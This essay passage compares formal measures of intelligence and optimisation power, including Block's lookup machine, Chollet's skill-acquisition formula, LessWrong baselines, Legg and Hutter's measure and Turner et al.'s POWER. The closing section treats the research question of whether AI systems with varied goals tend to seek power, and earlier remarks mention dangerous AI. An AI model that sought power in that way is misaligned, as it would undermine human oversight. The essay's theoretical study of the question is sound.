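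Counting the password as part of the idiot's equipment, and not his "program", means separating his memory from his thinking. Programmers often keep code and data apart, but a large language model stores both facts and ways of using them in the same numbers, and brains probably don't separate the two any more cleanly.

Suppose the password is 12 characters chosen at random from 62 letters and digits. There are about 3.2 × 10²¹ possibilities, so typing the right one counts as about 71 bits of optimisation. A clever person who forgets a formula can sometimes derive it again, but nobody can derive a random password. A machine that tried a billion passwords a second would take about 51,000 years on average to find it.

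An observer could try to subtract what the idiot was told by choosing a base measure that already allows for his knowing the password. Logging in then earns almost no bits, because anyone who knew the password would probably do it. But Einstein also learned a great deal of physics from teachers and journals, so an observer who subtracts the password needs a reason not to subtract the physics he learned.

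### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that only looks up stored answers to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else.

People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The programmers perhaps choose the replies by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin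 with those three sentences, and so on.

The machine can keep this up for an hour, whatever the judge types. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list.

Block also gives human examples. An idiot with a photographic memory could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers supplied the lines. A man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He is certain to get one point from the two games, through a win and a loss or two draws, even if he knows nothing about chess beyond how to move the pieces. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He would still count Martians as intelligent if they processed information quite differently from humans.

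One objection is that this machine, like the giant lookup table that Yudkowsky's readers discussed, would be impossibly large. Block quotes a rough estimate that an hour's test allows some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He answers that a definition fails if an unintelligent thing could satisfy it, even if no such thing will ever exist. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in the amount of search. A defender of the definition could therefore add that the replies must come from a process that avoids such an explosion. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, because the definition now refers to what happens inside the machine.

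*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's verbal behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence. Block considers one possible shortcoming, that a machine recorded last year can't discuss this week's news, and replies that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either. Crusoe would still remember the news the day after hearing it, whereas the machine's conversations end after an hour. Block can answer this by making the recordings longer, since his argument seems to need only a long enough list.

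A partial version of the machine exists for checkers. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues used a stored table of about 39 trillion endgame positions to prove, in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* calls a program that plays provably correct checkers the most powerful possible optimiser for the game, though perhaps not the most efficient. A player that took every one of that program's moves from a table would score just as many bits of optimisation power.

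Block's machine shows that stored answers can replace intelligence in producing behaviour, but not that all knowledge can do so. The machine's list already contains the right reply to every remark, while an electrician who knows Ohm's law still has to work out where the law applies.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher, tried to measure how much of a system's skill comes from built-in knowledge and training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task such as chess is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it by adding either. ARC Prize, which runs a test based on his ideas, writes that unlimited amounts of either let developers "buy" skill.

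Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition uses four quantities:

- Skill is how well the system performs a task after training.
- Priors are the information about the task that the system has before training begins.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training covered.

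In words, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

In symbols, each task contributes:

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)

Here θ is the skill level the system must reach, and ω is a weight that makes different tasks comparable. C is a curriculum, meaning a course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers the curricula that bring the system up to θ.

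Chollet takes the other three terms from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. H(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given y. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and R the shortest program that performs as well as possible in training. Then:

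P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] ÷ H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | system at step *t*) − H(S | system and data at step *t*)] ÷ H(S)

GD = H(S | R) ÷ H(S)

P is the share of the solution the system already had, and E adds up the information that each step of training supplies. Information the system already holds adds nothing to E, but information it forgets and has to be given again counts twice. GD is zero if the program that does best in training also works in the test.

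This is a division, like Yudkowsky's, but the divisor is information instead of physical resources. Chollet mentions that one could also ask how efficiently a system uses computing, time and energy, but he leaves them out of his formula. A program that spends a year on a supercomputer studying 10 examples can therefore score higher than one that learns the same skill from 20 examples in a second. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the definition a little differently, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and structural priors they required. If "speed" is measured in clock time, that version would rank the two programs differently.

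### Ten examples or ten thousand

Suppose Ella and Finn both learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and both get 90 per cent right in the same test. Ella has seen 10 labelled photographs and Finn has seen 10,000. Both started with 10 units of relevant information. Ella's photographs gave her another 10 units, while Finn's gave him 190, because most of them repeated what he already knew. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.8 for both, the formula in words gives these scores:

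| Learner | Photographs | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.60 |
| Finn | 10,000 | 10 | 190 | 0.36 |
| Ella, if her parents were mushroom pickers | 10 | 190 | 10 | 0.36 |

Ella scores ten times as high as Finn, rather than a thousand times, because the formula counts relevant new information instead of photographs. In the last row, she learns just as quickly from the photographs, but she had already learned most of what she needed in childhood. An observer who knew only the number of photographs would wrongly give her the higher score of 3.60.

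The generalisation difficulty would probably differ too. Finn's larger collection is likely to include something close to most of the mushrooms in the test, so his generalisation difficulty might be 0.2, which would reduce his score to 0.09. The mushroom pickers' daughter would then score four times as high, although both had 200 units of information in total, because generalisation difficulty compares the test only with the training material and not with what the learner already knew.

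Chollet's approach also handles the bank password well. The idiot's priors contain the whole solution, and he has no skill at opening accounts whose passwords nobody has told him. His average score over many accounts is close to zero.

### Can anyone measure what a learner already knew?

The figures in the mushroom example are invented, and nobody knows how to work them out for a real person. No program can calculate H for every input, and even an estimate would require a full description of the learner at the start. People are also born with priors from evolution. Chollet's practical solution is to test people and AI systems on tasks that need only a small, stated set of priors, close to those he thinks humans are born with. This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't measure how large the priors are.

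In the exact version of the formula, the divisor P + E also fails to separate good learners from bad ones, as long as they forget nothing. If Ella's learning ends with the program S, then a very short program, "run Ella on these photographs", can produce S from her initial state and the data. Her priors and experience together therefore account for nearly all of S. The same is true of Finn, and of a machine that has S built in from the start, so P + E is close to 1 for all three. Ella can still score higher than Finn because of the generalisation difficulty, but not because she was given less information. The informal version avoids this problem only because it leaves open how to count the information.

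Another difficulty is that knowledge helps people learn. Suppose two equally able twins take up Portuguese, and one has already studied Spanish. That twin will learn Portuguese faster. Chollet's formula counts the Spanish as a prior, so it needn't rate that twin as more intelligent, which seems right.

Suppose the same twin had instead studied how to learn languages, for instance how to space out revision and look for patterns in grammar. These methods contain hardly any information about Portuguese, so they add little to her priors, yet they let her learn from fewer lessons. Her score rises, and it would rise for Finnish or Japanese too. The informal formula therefore counts knowledge about a task as a resource and knowledge of how to learn as intelligence. This distinction is sensible, but a lot of knowledge is of both kinds. A student who learns Latin grammar learns something about Portuguese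 and also something about how to study any grammar.

### Fluid and crystallised ability

Many people would count some of this knowledge as intelligence. In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skills they have built up, such as vocabulary. On average, fluid ability starts to decline fairly early in adult life, while crystallised ability holds up or grows for decades longer. Cattell thought that crystallised ability comes partly from using fluid ability to learn.

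His account explains why knowledge can be evidence of intelligence without being the same thing. If two people went to the same schools and read the same newspapers, the one with the larger vocabulary probably learned more from the same material. The inference fails if one of them went to much better schools, just as comparing two people's incomes is a poor way to judge their business talent if one of them inherited a fortune.

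Still, people also treat knowledge as part of intelligence, not only as evidence of it. Suppose a doctor of 60 recognises a rare disease at once, and a new graduate with a quicker mind needs a week to work it out. Under Chollet's definition, most of the older doctor's advantage would count as priors, and the graduate might well rate as more intelligent. Many patients would call the older doctor more intelligent, and that isn't obviously a misuse of the word. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker similarly doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

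Brain injury can impair learning without lowering IQ. Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form new memories in 1953, when a surgeon removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy. William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that his IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 after it. Later work showed that he could still learn some movements through practice but could hardly acquire any skill that depended on remembering new facts. By Chollet's standard, his intelligence had fallen a long way, although his IQ had not fallen.

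### Otto's notebook

In all these examples, the knowledge is inside the skull. Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that knowledge written on paper can also be part of someone's mind. In their thought experiment, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

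Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened his notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. The notebook does for him what memory does for her. Its information, together with his wish to see the exhibition, explains his walk to the museum in the same way that Inga's memory helps explain hers. Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to every book a person owns. They count the notebook because Otto nearly always has it with him, consults it without difficulty and trusts what it says.

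In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), one of the leading replies, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that something can be closely connected to a person's thinking without being part of it. Written words get their meaning from conventions among readers, but Adams and Aizawa think brain states have meaning without such conventions. Human memory also has features that a notebook lacks. For example, people who hear a list tend to remember the beginning and end best.

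These are good reasons for psychologists to study notebooks and memories separately. They are weaker as an objection to Clark and Chalmers's explanation of Otto's walk, which relies only on the notebook's role in guiding what he does. Someone could also accept that Otto and Inga are alike but conclude instead that the mind includes only the thinking that uses stored facts, not the facts themselves.

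It makes little difference to the village idiot example who is right. If he forgets the password but has it written on a slip of paper that he always carries and trusts, Clark and Chalmers can say that he still knows it. The slip may then be part of his mind, but knowing the password didn't make him clever when he remembered it, so having it on the slip doesn't make him clever either.

Tools that process information are harder to classify. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides Clark and Chalmers's argument into two parts, one about beliefs like Otto's and the other about processing outside the brain. Her example of the second is a woman who always keeps a calculator clipped to her and uses it consistently. Unlike Otto's notebook, the calculator works out answers that nobody has stored in it. If the calculator is part of the woman's mind, then buying it made her better at sums she has never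 seen before.

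## Do later formal measures of optimisation leave resources out?

Philosophers can leave it unsettled whether a calculator belongs to the mind of the woman who wears it, but anyone who writes a formula for optimisation has to decide, at least by implication, because the formula either allows for the calculator or doesn't. Several people have tried to make Yudkowsky's measure precise since 2008, and Legg and Hutter had already built a different kind of formal measure.

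### What would have happened anyway

How Yudkowsky's formula treats resources depends mostly on the base measure. An observer can count all outcomes equally, as his simplest examples do, or weight each outcome by how likely it would be without the agent.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, developed the second reading. The post assumes a default distribution *p*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. A score of two bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening anyway. One example in the discussion under the post is a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. If a cleaner comes on half of all days, it scores 1 bit for the same tidy room.

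The choice of base measure makes a large difference to the measured optimisation power of people with unequal resources. Suppose three people rank 16 possible outcomes in the same order, and each achieves the second best.

- A clerk has no special advantages. Whether he does nothing or acts at random, he is equally likely to get any of the 16 outcomes.
- An heir has a trust fund that pays out by itself. Whatever she does, she gets one of the four best outcomes, and if she does nothing or acts at random they are equally likely.
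- A minister can bring about any of the four best outcomes by signing one of four decrees. If she signs nothing, her prospects are the same as the clerk's.

| Agent | All outcomes count equally | Baseline: agent does nothing | Baseline: agent acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Heir | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Minister | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |

If all outcomes count equally, the heir gets full credit for her fund and the minister for her office. The do-nothing baseline already includes what the fund does, so the heir scores only 1 bit. But the minister still gets credit for her office, because it achieves nothing until she uses it. Most money, tools and weapons also achieve nothing until someone uses them, so a do-nothing baseline removes credit only for advantages that work by themselves.

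### Replacing the agent with noise

The random baseline comes from a comment on an earlier attempt to formalise the measure. Alex Altair (2012) asked in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* what "in the absence of an optimiser" could mean. The agent's matter might be gone, or present but inactive, and it is not obvious what counts as inactivity for something like evolution or a forest fire.

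To separate optimisation power from physical power, the commenter suggested replacing the agent's output with random noise. If an AI can affect the world only through a network connection that carries a billion bits a second, an observer can give equal weight to every signal it might send. For a human, the equivalent signals would be every pattern of nerve signals the brain could send down the spinal cord. A man isn't less intelligent because paralysis stops his brain's signals from raising his arm, or because he is in prison.

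Another reader pointed out that the score would then depend on the cause of the paralysis. Damage to the nerves would leave the set of possible signals unchanged, while damage to the brain might reduce it. The proposal puts the agent boundary at the top of the spinal cord, which is a reasonable choice but not the only possible one.

Altair objected that random output can be very destructive, and more so if the agent has powerful equipment. A car steered at random hits things, while a car that does nothing stays still. This brings resources back into the score. Suppose a general has eight buttons, seven of which launch missiles at his own capital, while the eighth does nothing. He scores 3 bits for pressing the eighth, while a civilian with eight disconnected buttons scores 0 bits for the same peaceful outcome. The random baseline raises the general's score because nearly anything he could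 do with his missiles is bad, whereas it lowered the minister's because nearly anything she could do with her office was good.

### What disappears with the agent?

Some readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disliked using any counterfactual baseline. One argued that if you knew everything about the world, nothing would surprise you, so nothing would be an optimiser. The reply was that bits of optimisation measure the distance between the actual world and a fixed alternative. For example, someone who becomes more certain that a room would have stayed untidy without a robot should give the robot more credit for tidying it.

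That answers the objection, but the observer still has to construct the alternative. A comment on the post's sequel returns to the passenger whose friend is driving her to the airport. Her actual beliefs can't serve as the baseline, because she expects to arrive by whatever route her friend takes. She needs a version of her beliefs in which the driver turns at random and everything else stays the same. To construct it, she must first decide what counts as part of the agent, so that she knows which beliefs to set aside.

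How the measure treats resources depends on what we remove when we imagine the world without the agent. If we remove a billionaire and her fortune, everything the fortune brings about counts as her achievement. If we remove only the billionaire and her bank still manages the money, its ordinary growth belongs to the baseline and she gets credit only for the rest.

One critic thought that finding the default distribution was the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert. A default distribution that reflects this must already include a judgement about what makes goals easy or hard, which is close to what the measure was supposed to provide. One participant instead recommended a controlled experiment that compares what happens in the messy room with and without the robot, from the same starting state. This works for robots, but it cannot measure what a minister contributed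 to a country, because nobody can rerun the country's history without the minister.

### The idiot king and the brilliant peasant

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, was willing to count resources. In 2012 he asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether anyone had a fully defined measure. A commenter complained that Yudkowsky's measure left out limits on resources, so exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would score highest. Armstrong replied that the measure includes resource use implicitly because it scores the outcome achieved. If somebody will smash an AI unless it produces something within a year, and it is still searching when the year ends, it scores zero.

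The commenter answered that exhaustive search would then score differently with ten minutes than with ten years. Armstrong accepted this, and thought the score should belong to a particular system, "agent+code+hardware+power available", rather than to an algorithm by itself.

In a second post that year, he wrote that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search program running across the whole internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, the British wartime code-breaking computer. He didn't consider this a drawback, because he wanted to measure how powerful a system is. That is sensible for someone worried about dangerous AI, since a mediocre program with a million computers may do more harm than a brilliant one with a single computer. But it means accepting the critics' main point, that the bits don't measure intelligence.

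The number of bits doesn't reliably measure the king's resources either. Armstrong describes an agent that has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible outcomes, and the agent scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer, it still prints 0 but scores about 66 bits. The better printer lets the agent produce more outcomes, but the extra ones are all worse than the 0 it could already print.

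Armstrong also noticed that the base measure describes worlds without the system, while the outcome the system achieves is a world that contains it. Comparing the two requires treating some worlds as "the same apart from the king", which is hard to make precise because a king's existence affects many other things.

### Power and effort

Two tasks can also have the same score in bits even though one is far harder. Toby's tasks, producing ten million identical binary digits and producing a pleasant song of the same length, suggested this. A commenter under Armstrong's first post gave an example where the scores can be exactly equal. In one task, a program receives two numbers, *x* and *z*, and must find a *y* such that *x* + *y* = *z*. In the other, it receives a logical formula and must find true and false values for the variables that give the formula a required result.

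Suppose both answers are 100 binary digits long and each task has only one right answer. A random guess then succeeds once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so each success counts as 100 bits. But the first task is a subtraction, while nobody knows a fast method for the second that works on every formula. The commenter concluded that a definition is not much use if it gives a desk calculator the same score as a machine that could solve all such logical problems.

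Yudkowsky answered Toby by pointing to the work of inventing the short program, and his original post made a similar point about Deep Blue. The programmers performed a single act of optimisation when they built Deep Blue, while Deep Blue itself has to optimise each game separately.

A later commenter under that post considered adding up the bits from every attempt. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally weighted states scores 3 bits the first time. If it solves the puzzle again, the total is 6 bits, although the machine is no stronger. The commenter proposed calling the total "optimisation pressure" and using "optimisation power" for the number of bits an observer should expect from one attempt. If a less reliable machine reaches the best state once and the second best twice, it has exerted 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 bits of pressure, or about 2.3 per attempt. Its optimisation power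 could still be close to 3 bits if those attempts were unlucky.

Another reader of the post distinguished power from effort. Power is the effect that people see other minds have on the world, regardless of how those minds search for solutions. Effort depends on the search method, and is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the work done in each round. The subtraction and the logical problem require the same power by this definition, but a program that solved the logical problem by guessing would need up to 2¹⁰⁰ rounds, while the subtraction takes about a hundred steps.

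This explains why bits and difficulty can differ, but effort measures only the work of searching. Dividing by effort would give a genius's score to an idiot king who gives his army the first order that comes into his head, just as dividing by resources gave too high a score to the minister who signed a decree.

### Altair's rate of growth

Altair wanted to replace the preference ordering with a utility function, so that the measure would reflect how much better one outcome is than another. He also wanted to measure optimisation from moment to moment. His tentative formula for optimisation power (OP) was:

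OP = (rate at which expected utility is rising) ÷ |expected utility|

The vertical bars mean any minus sign is dropped. Altair chose this form partly because he thought a constant level of optimisation power should make expected utility grow exponentially. Optimisers can use their gains to make further gains, much as savings earn compound interest.

Suppose two investors each have utility proportional to their wealth. If one's expected utility rises from 100 to 110 in a year and the other's rises from 1,000 to 1,100, the formula gives both a score of about 0.1. The richer investor gets no credit for starting out richer, which is what Yudkowsky's critics had asked for. But both investors might simply have left their money in the same savings account, which takes no cleverness.

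The formula also depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If we add 100 to every utility, the first investor goes from 200 to 210 and scores about 0.05, although none of his choices would change. Altair knew this and suggested that utility might have a natural zero, because an agent with no resources can't do anything and so would have an expected utility of zero. Setting the zero there makes resources part of the definition. A commenter replied that Altair was confusing how good the world is now with the means of making it better later. This seems right, since a contented hermit may have high utility but few means. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a later post, called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

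The comments under Altair's post contain another formula, which deserves more attention than it got:

OP = (expected utility of the chosen action − average over all the agent's options) ÷ standard deviation over those options

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the score, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number. Suppose a minister has three options worth 0, 1,000 and 2,000 to her, and a clerk has three worth 0, 1 and 2 to him. If both pick the best, both score about 1.2, so the score doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Extra options add little if their utilities are evenly spaced, since the score for picking the best one never exceeds about 1.7. But the score still depends on the mix of good and bad options. The general scores about 2.6 for leaving seven missile buttons alone, if pressing any of them would be equally bad.

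### Why a measure based on utility turns back into utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* was inspired by Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which turned the vague idea of information into a quantity measured in bits. The paper aimed to derive an equally useful quantity from utility functions.

Yudkowsky's measure can give a higher score to an action that the agent would reject. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of 1/3. A safe action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble that gives the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time has an expected utility of 2, but scores 0.79 bits on average.

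One attempt to correct this asks how much of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as *x*, the outcome achieved. Because utility has no natural zero, the post measures it from the worst outcome, *w*:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ [Σ *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*w*)) over outcomes *y* at least as good as *x* ÷ the same sum over all outcomes]

The best of the three outcomes then scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises that score to 1.58 bits, but a useful measure should not depend on outcomes that cannot happen.

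A sequel in August 2023 set out what a good measure should do. It should compare the outcomes an action makes likely with the default distribution, and meet these conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
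5. Of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of the two actions' scores.
7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

The sequel proves that any measure meeting the first six conditions is just expected utility on a particular scale. The sixth condition means that each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of these. The fifth means that these scores rank all actions, including gambles, exactly as the utilities do. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two scales that agree about every gamble can differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth condition sets the zero at the default, so only the unit is left to choose. One simple choice is the difference between two fixed outcomes, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

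OP = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) ÷ (*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₂))

In the example, the default is worth 7/3. If the unit is the difference between the best and worst outcomes, the safe action scores about 0.17 and the gamble about −0.08. Those scores are reasonable, but they add no information to expected utility.

The first six conditions don't contradict one another, although people call this an impossibility result. They conflict with the seventh, which is informal. According to the sequel, a subtler choice of unit might produce something interesting.

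The fifth condition, that better results earn higher scores, also makes it impossible to leave resources out, because better results often come from a better starting position. Under the do-nothing baseline, the minister and the clerk have the same default distribution. If she signs the worst of her four decrees, she gets the fourth-best outcome. If he gets the fifth best through extraordinary ingenuity, every measure that meets the condition must still score her higher.

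One reader questioned it with the example of someone who can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The reader asked why the job, if it pays more, should count as more optimisation than the robbery, which is harder to pull off. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation should count, and that the desirability of what someone achieves can roughly indicate how wide a range of options they had. A person's range of options is power in the ordinary sense, so on this view a measure of optimisation is partly meant to measure power.

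### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the sixth condition. His measure starts from the amount by which an action disturbs the default distribution, whether for better or worse. For an action that improves matters, the score is the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well:

OP = minimum of D(*p* ‖ *p*′) over all distributions *p*′ with expected utility at least as high as the action's

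Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Taking the minimum means an agent gets no credit for wasted motion. A separate term gives negative scores to actions that make things worse.

Garrabrant's formula deals rather well with the AI that builds a Dyson sphere to make sure a coin doesn't come up heads. Suppose a child who pockets the coin reduces the probability of heads from one half to one in a thousand, while the AI reduces it to one in a million. Yudkowsky's formula gives both just under 1 bit, while Garrabrant's gives the child about 4 bits and the AI about 9. But the AI still gets credit for the energy of its star, as it did under Yudkowsky's extension to plans.

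*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, which came out of a 2024 research camp on AI safety, uses a reference agent as the baseline. An observer puts the reference agent and the agent under study in the same environment and compares how well they do. The reference agent can be one that does nothing, but it doesn't have to be. A historian could judge the minister against an average politician in the same office, which would remove most of the advantage the office gives. The score would then depend on what average politicians are like, much as the "Fly-Q" test depended on the average pigeon.

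The post itself expresses scepticism about measures based only on rankings. If one agent gets the best or third-best outcome with equal probability, and another gets the second or fourth best, the ranking alone doesn't determine which did better when the probabilities vary. An observer can use the reference agent's probabilities to calculate bits, but adding those bits up over time becomes ordinary reward maximisation. According to *Defining optimization*, a description of a research programme, there is no accepted formal definition even of an optimising system, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

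### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent across many environments instead of scoring one outcome. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, sets it out as follows. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its policy π gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The value V of the policy in an environment μ is the total reward it can expect, with the steps weighted so that the total never exceeds 1. Its intelligence is:

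intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce. K(μ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces μ on a chosen reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. An environment with a 3-digit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 20-digit program about one in a million, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

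Legg and Hutter's formula leaves out external resources because it compares agents that have the same resources, averaging over all computable environments. All agents have the same finite set of actions. A billion dollars is part of the environment, as the commenter under Aird's post argued, and every agent placed there has the same chance to use it. The formula also sets no limit on computing, because it treats a policy as a list of probabilities, regardless of how they would be calculated. (Bounded optimality, discussed earlier, was an attempt to bring computing limits back in.)

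Legg and Hutter's measure leaves resources out because they assumed that agents differ only in their policies. To compare a chatbot with a factory robot, we have to decide which actions are available to both. Including crate lifting would credit the chatbot with an arm it doesn't have, while including only typing would ignore what the robot was built to do. The formula can't settle this choice, because the set of actions must be fixed before the formula can be applied.

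Knowledge is treated differently from money, since a policy can contain any amount of it. For example, the village idiot's policy includes typing the bank password, while Einstein's doesn't. This difference hardly matters on an ordinary reference machine. The password carries about 71 bits of information, so a program for an environment that rewards only that password would normally need to be at least about 71 bits long, and the environment would have a tiny weight.

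### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose two agents, X and Y, differ in only three environments:

| Environment | X's value | Y's value | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |

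Over these three environments, Y beats X by 0.59 to 0.53 on machine 1 but loses to X by 0.42 to 0.49 on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, and they discussed limiting the machine's complexity. They also relied on a standard theorem that changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, which is the same for all environments. But a constant of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

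Hibbard proved that, for any environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half the agent's value in that one environment. On this machine, the program "1" produces the chosen environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2. A program that begins with between 1 and *n* zeros followed by a 1 never finishes. Any other environment requires a program made up of *n* + 1 zeros followed by an ordinary program. If *n* is 10, all the other environments together have a weight of less than 1/1,024.

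If the chosen environment is chess, the measure becomes a chess rating. If the environment rewards an agent for typing the idiot's bank password, the idiot scores at least 1/2 and Einstein scores almost nothing. So even though the formula leaves the billion dollars out of the score, the choice of environment can make it rank agents by whether they know how to get the money.

In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that the ranking depends on the reference machine even for AIXI, the theoretical agent that was supposed to have the highest score. AIXI has a reference machine built into it, and it can score close to the minimum if the scorer uses a suitably different one.

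Hibbard showed that giving all environments equal weight to avoid favouritism can make the measure useless. He considered environments with a limited number of states, none of which ever occurs twice, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

To see why, suppose that the only rewards are 0 and 1. An agent is never in the same state twice. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for an action in some state, there is another that has been identical so far but gives 0. The agent cannot tell from its experience which one it is in, so its average reward across environments is 1/2 whatever it does, and an agent that always takes the same action would do as well as AIXI. Hibbard's result is related to the "no free lunch" theorems. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready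 (1997) state that if an algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, its performance on another class offsets the gain.

Hibbard thinks the physical universe meets the condition that no state ever recurs, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones. Weighting all environments equally removes this advantage, since the resemblance misleads in as many environments as it helps.

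Hibbard therefore proposed describing environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and setting minimum and maximum lengths for the programs. The minimum prevents a few very simple environments from dominating the score. The arithmetic makes it more likely that similar actions will have similar results, as they usually do in the physical world. He thought a measure's usefulness depends on how well its weights reflect the world in which people developed their idea of intelligence. Someone still has to decide which features of that world to include, and a world where agents can save, trade and hire one another would reward different policies from one where they can only push blocks.

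## Can power be defined without assuming intelligence?

Critics of optimisation power complained that, as a measure of intelligence, it also depends on resources. A measure of power has the opposite problem, because what people can do with money or office depends partly on how clever they are. One solution is to imagine the same user in every position and ask what that user could achieve from each.

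### A perfect chooser in every position

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power without assuming intelligence for simple artificial worlds. They wanted to know whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, so they needed a number for how much power each position gives. They started from a common view in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They call their measure POWER, in capitals, which distinguishes it from power in the ordinary sense.

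The world in their model consists of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number for what the agent gains at every step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a discount rate between 0 and 1. The best attainable value of a state is the total discounted reward that a perfect chooser would collect from there. The formula is:

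POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [best attainable value from s − reward at s]

The formula subtracts the reward at s because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per step, which keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent stands either in a corridor with one door or in a hall with three. Each door leads to a different room, and once the agent enters a room it stays there permanently. Under one particular goal, with γ = 0.9, the corridor's room gives a reward of 0.7 per step, and the hall's rooms give 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. From the hall, an agent that chooses perfectly enters the room with reward 0.9 and collects 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 8.1. Multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9. The same calculation for the corridor gives 0.7. For any single goal, the result is the reward of the best room the agent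 can reach.

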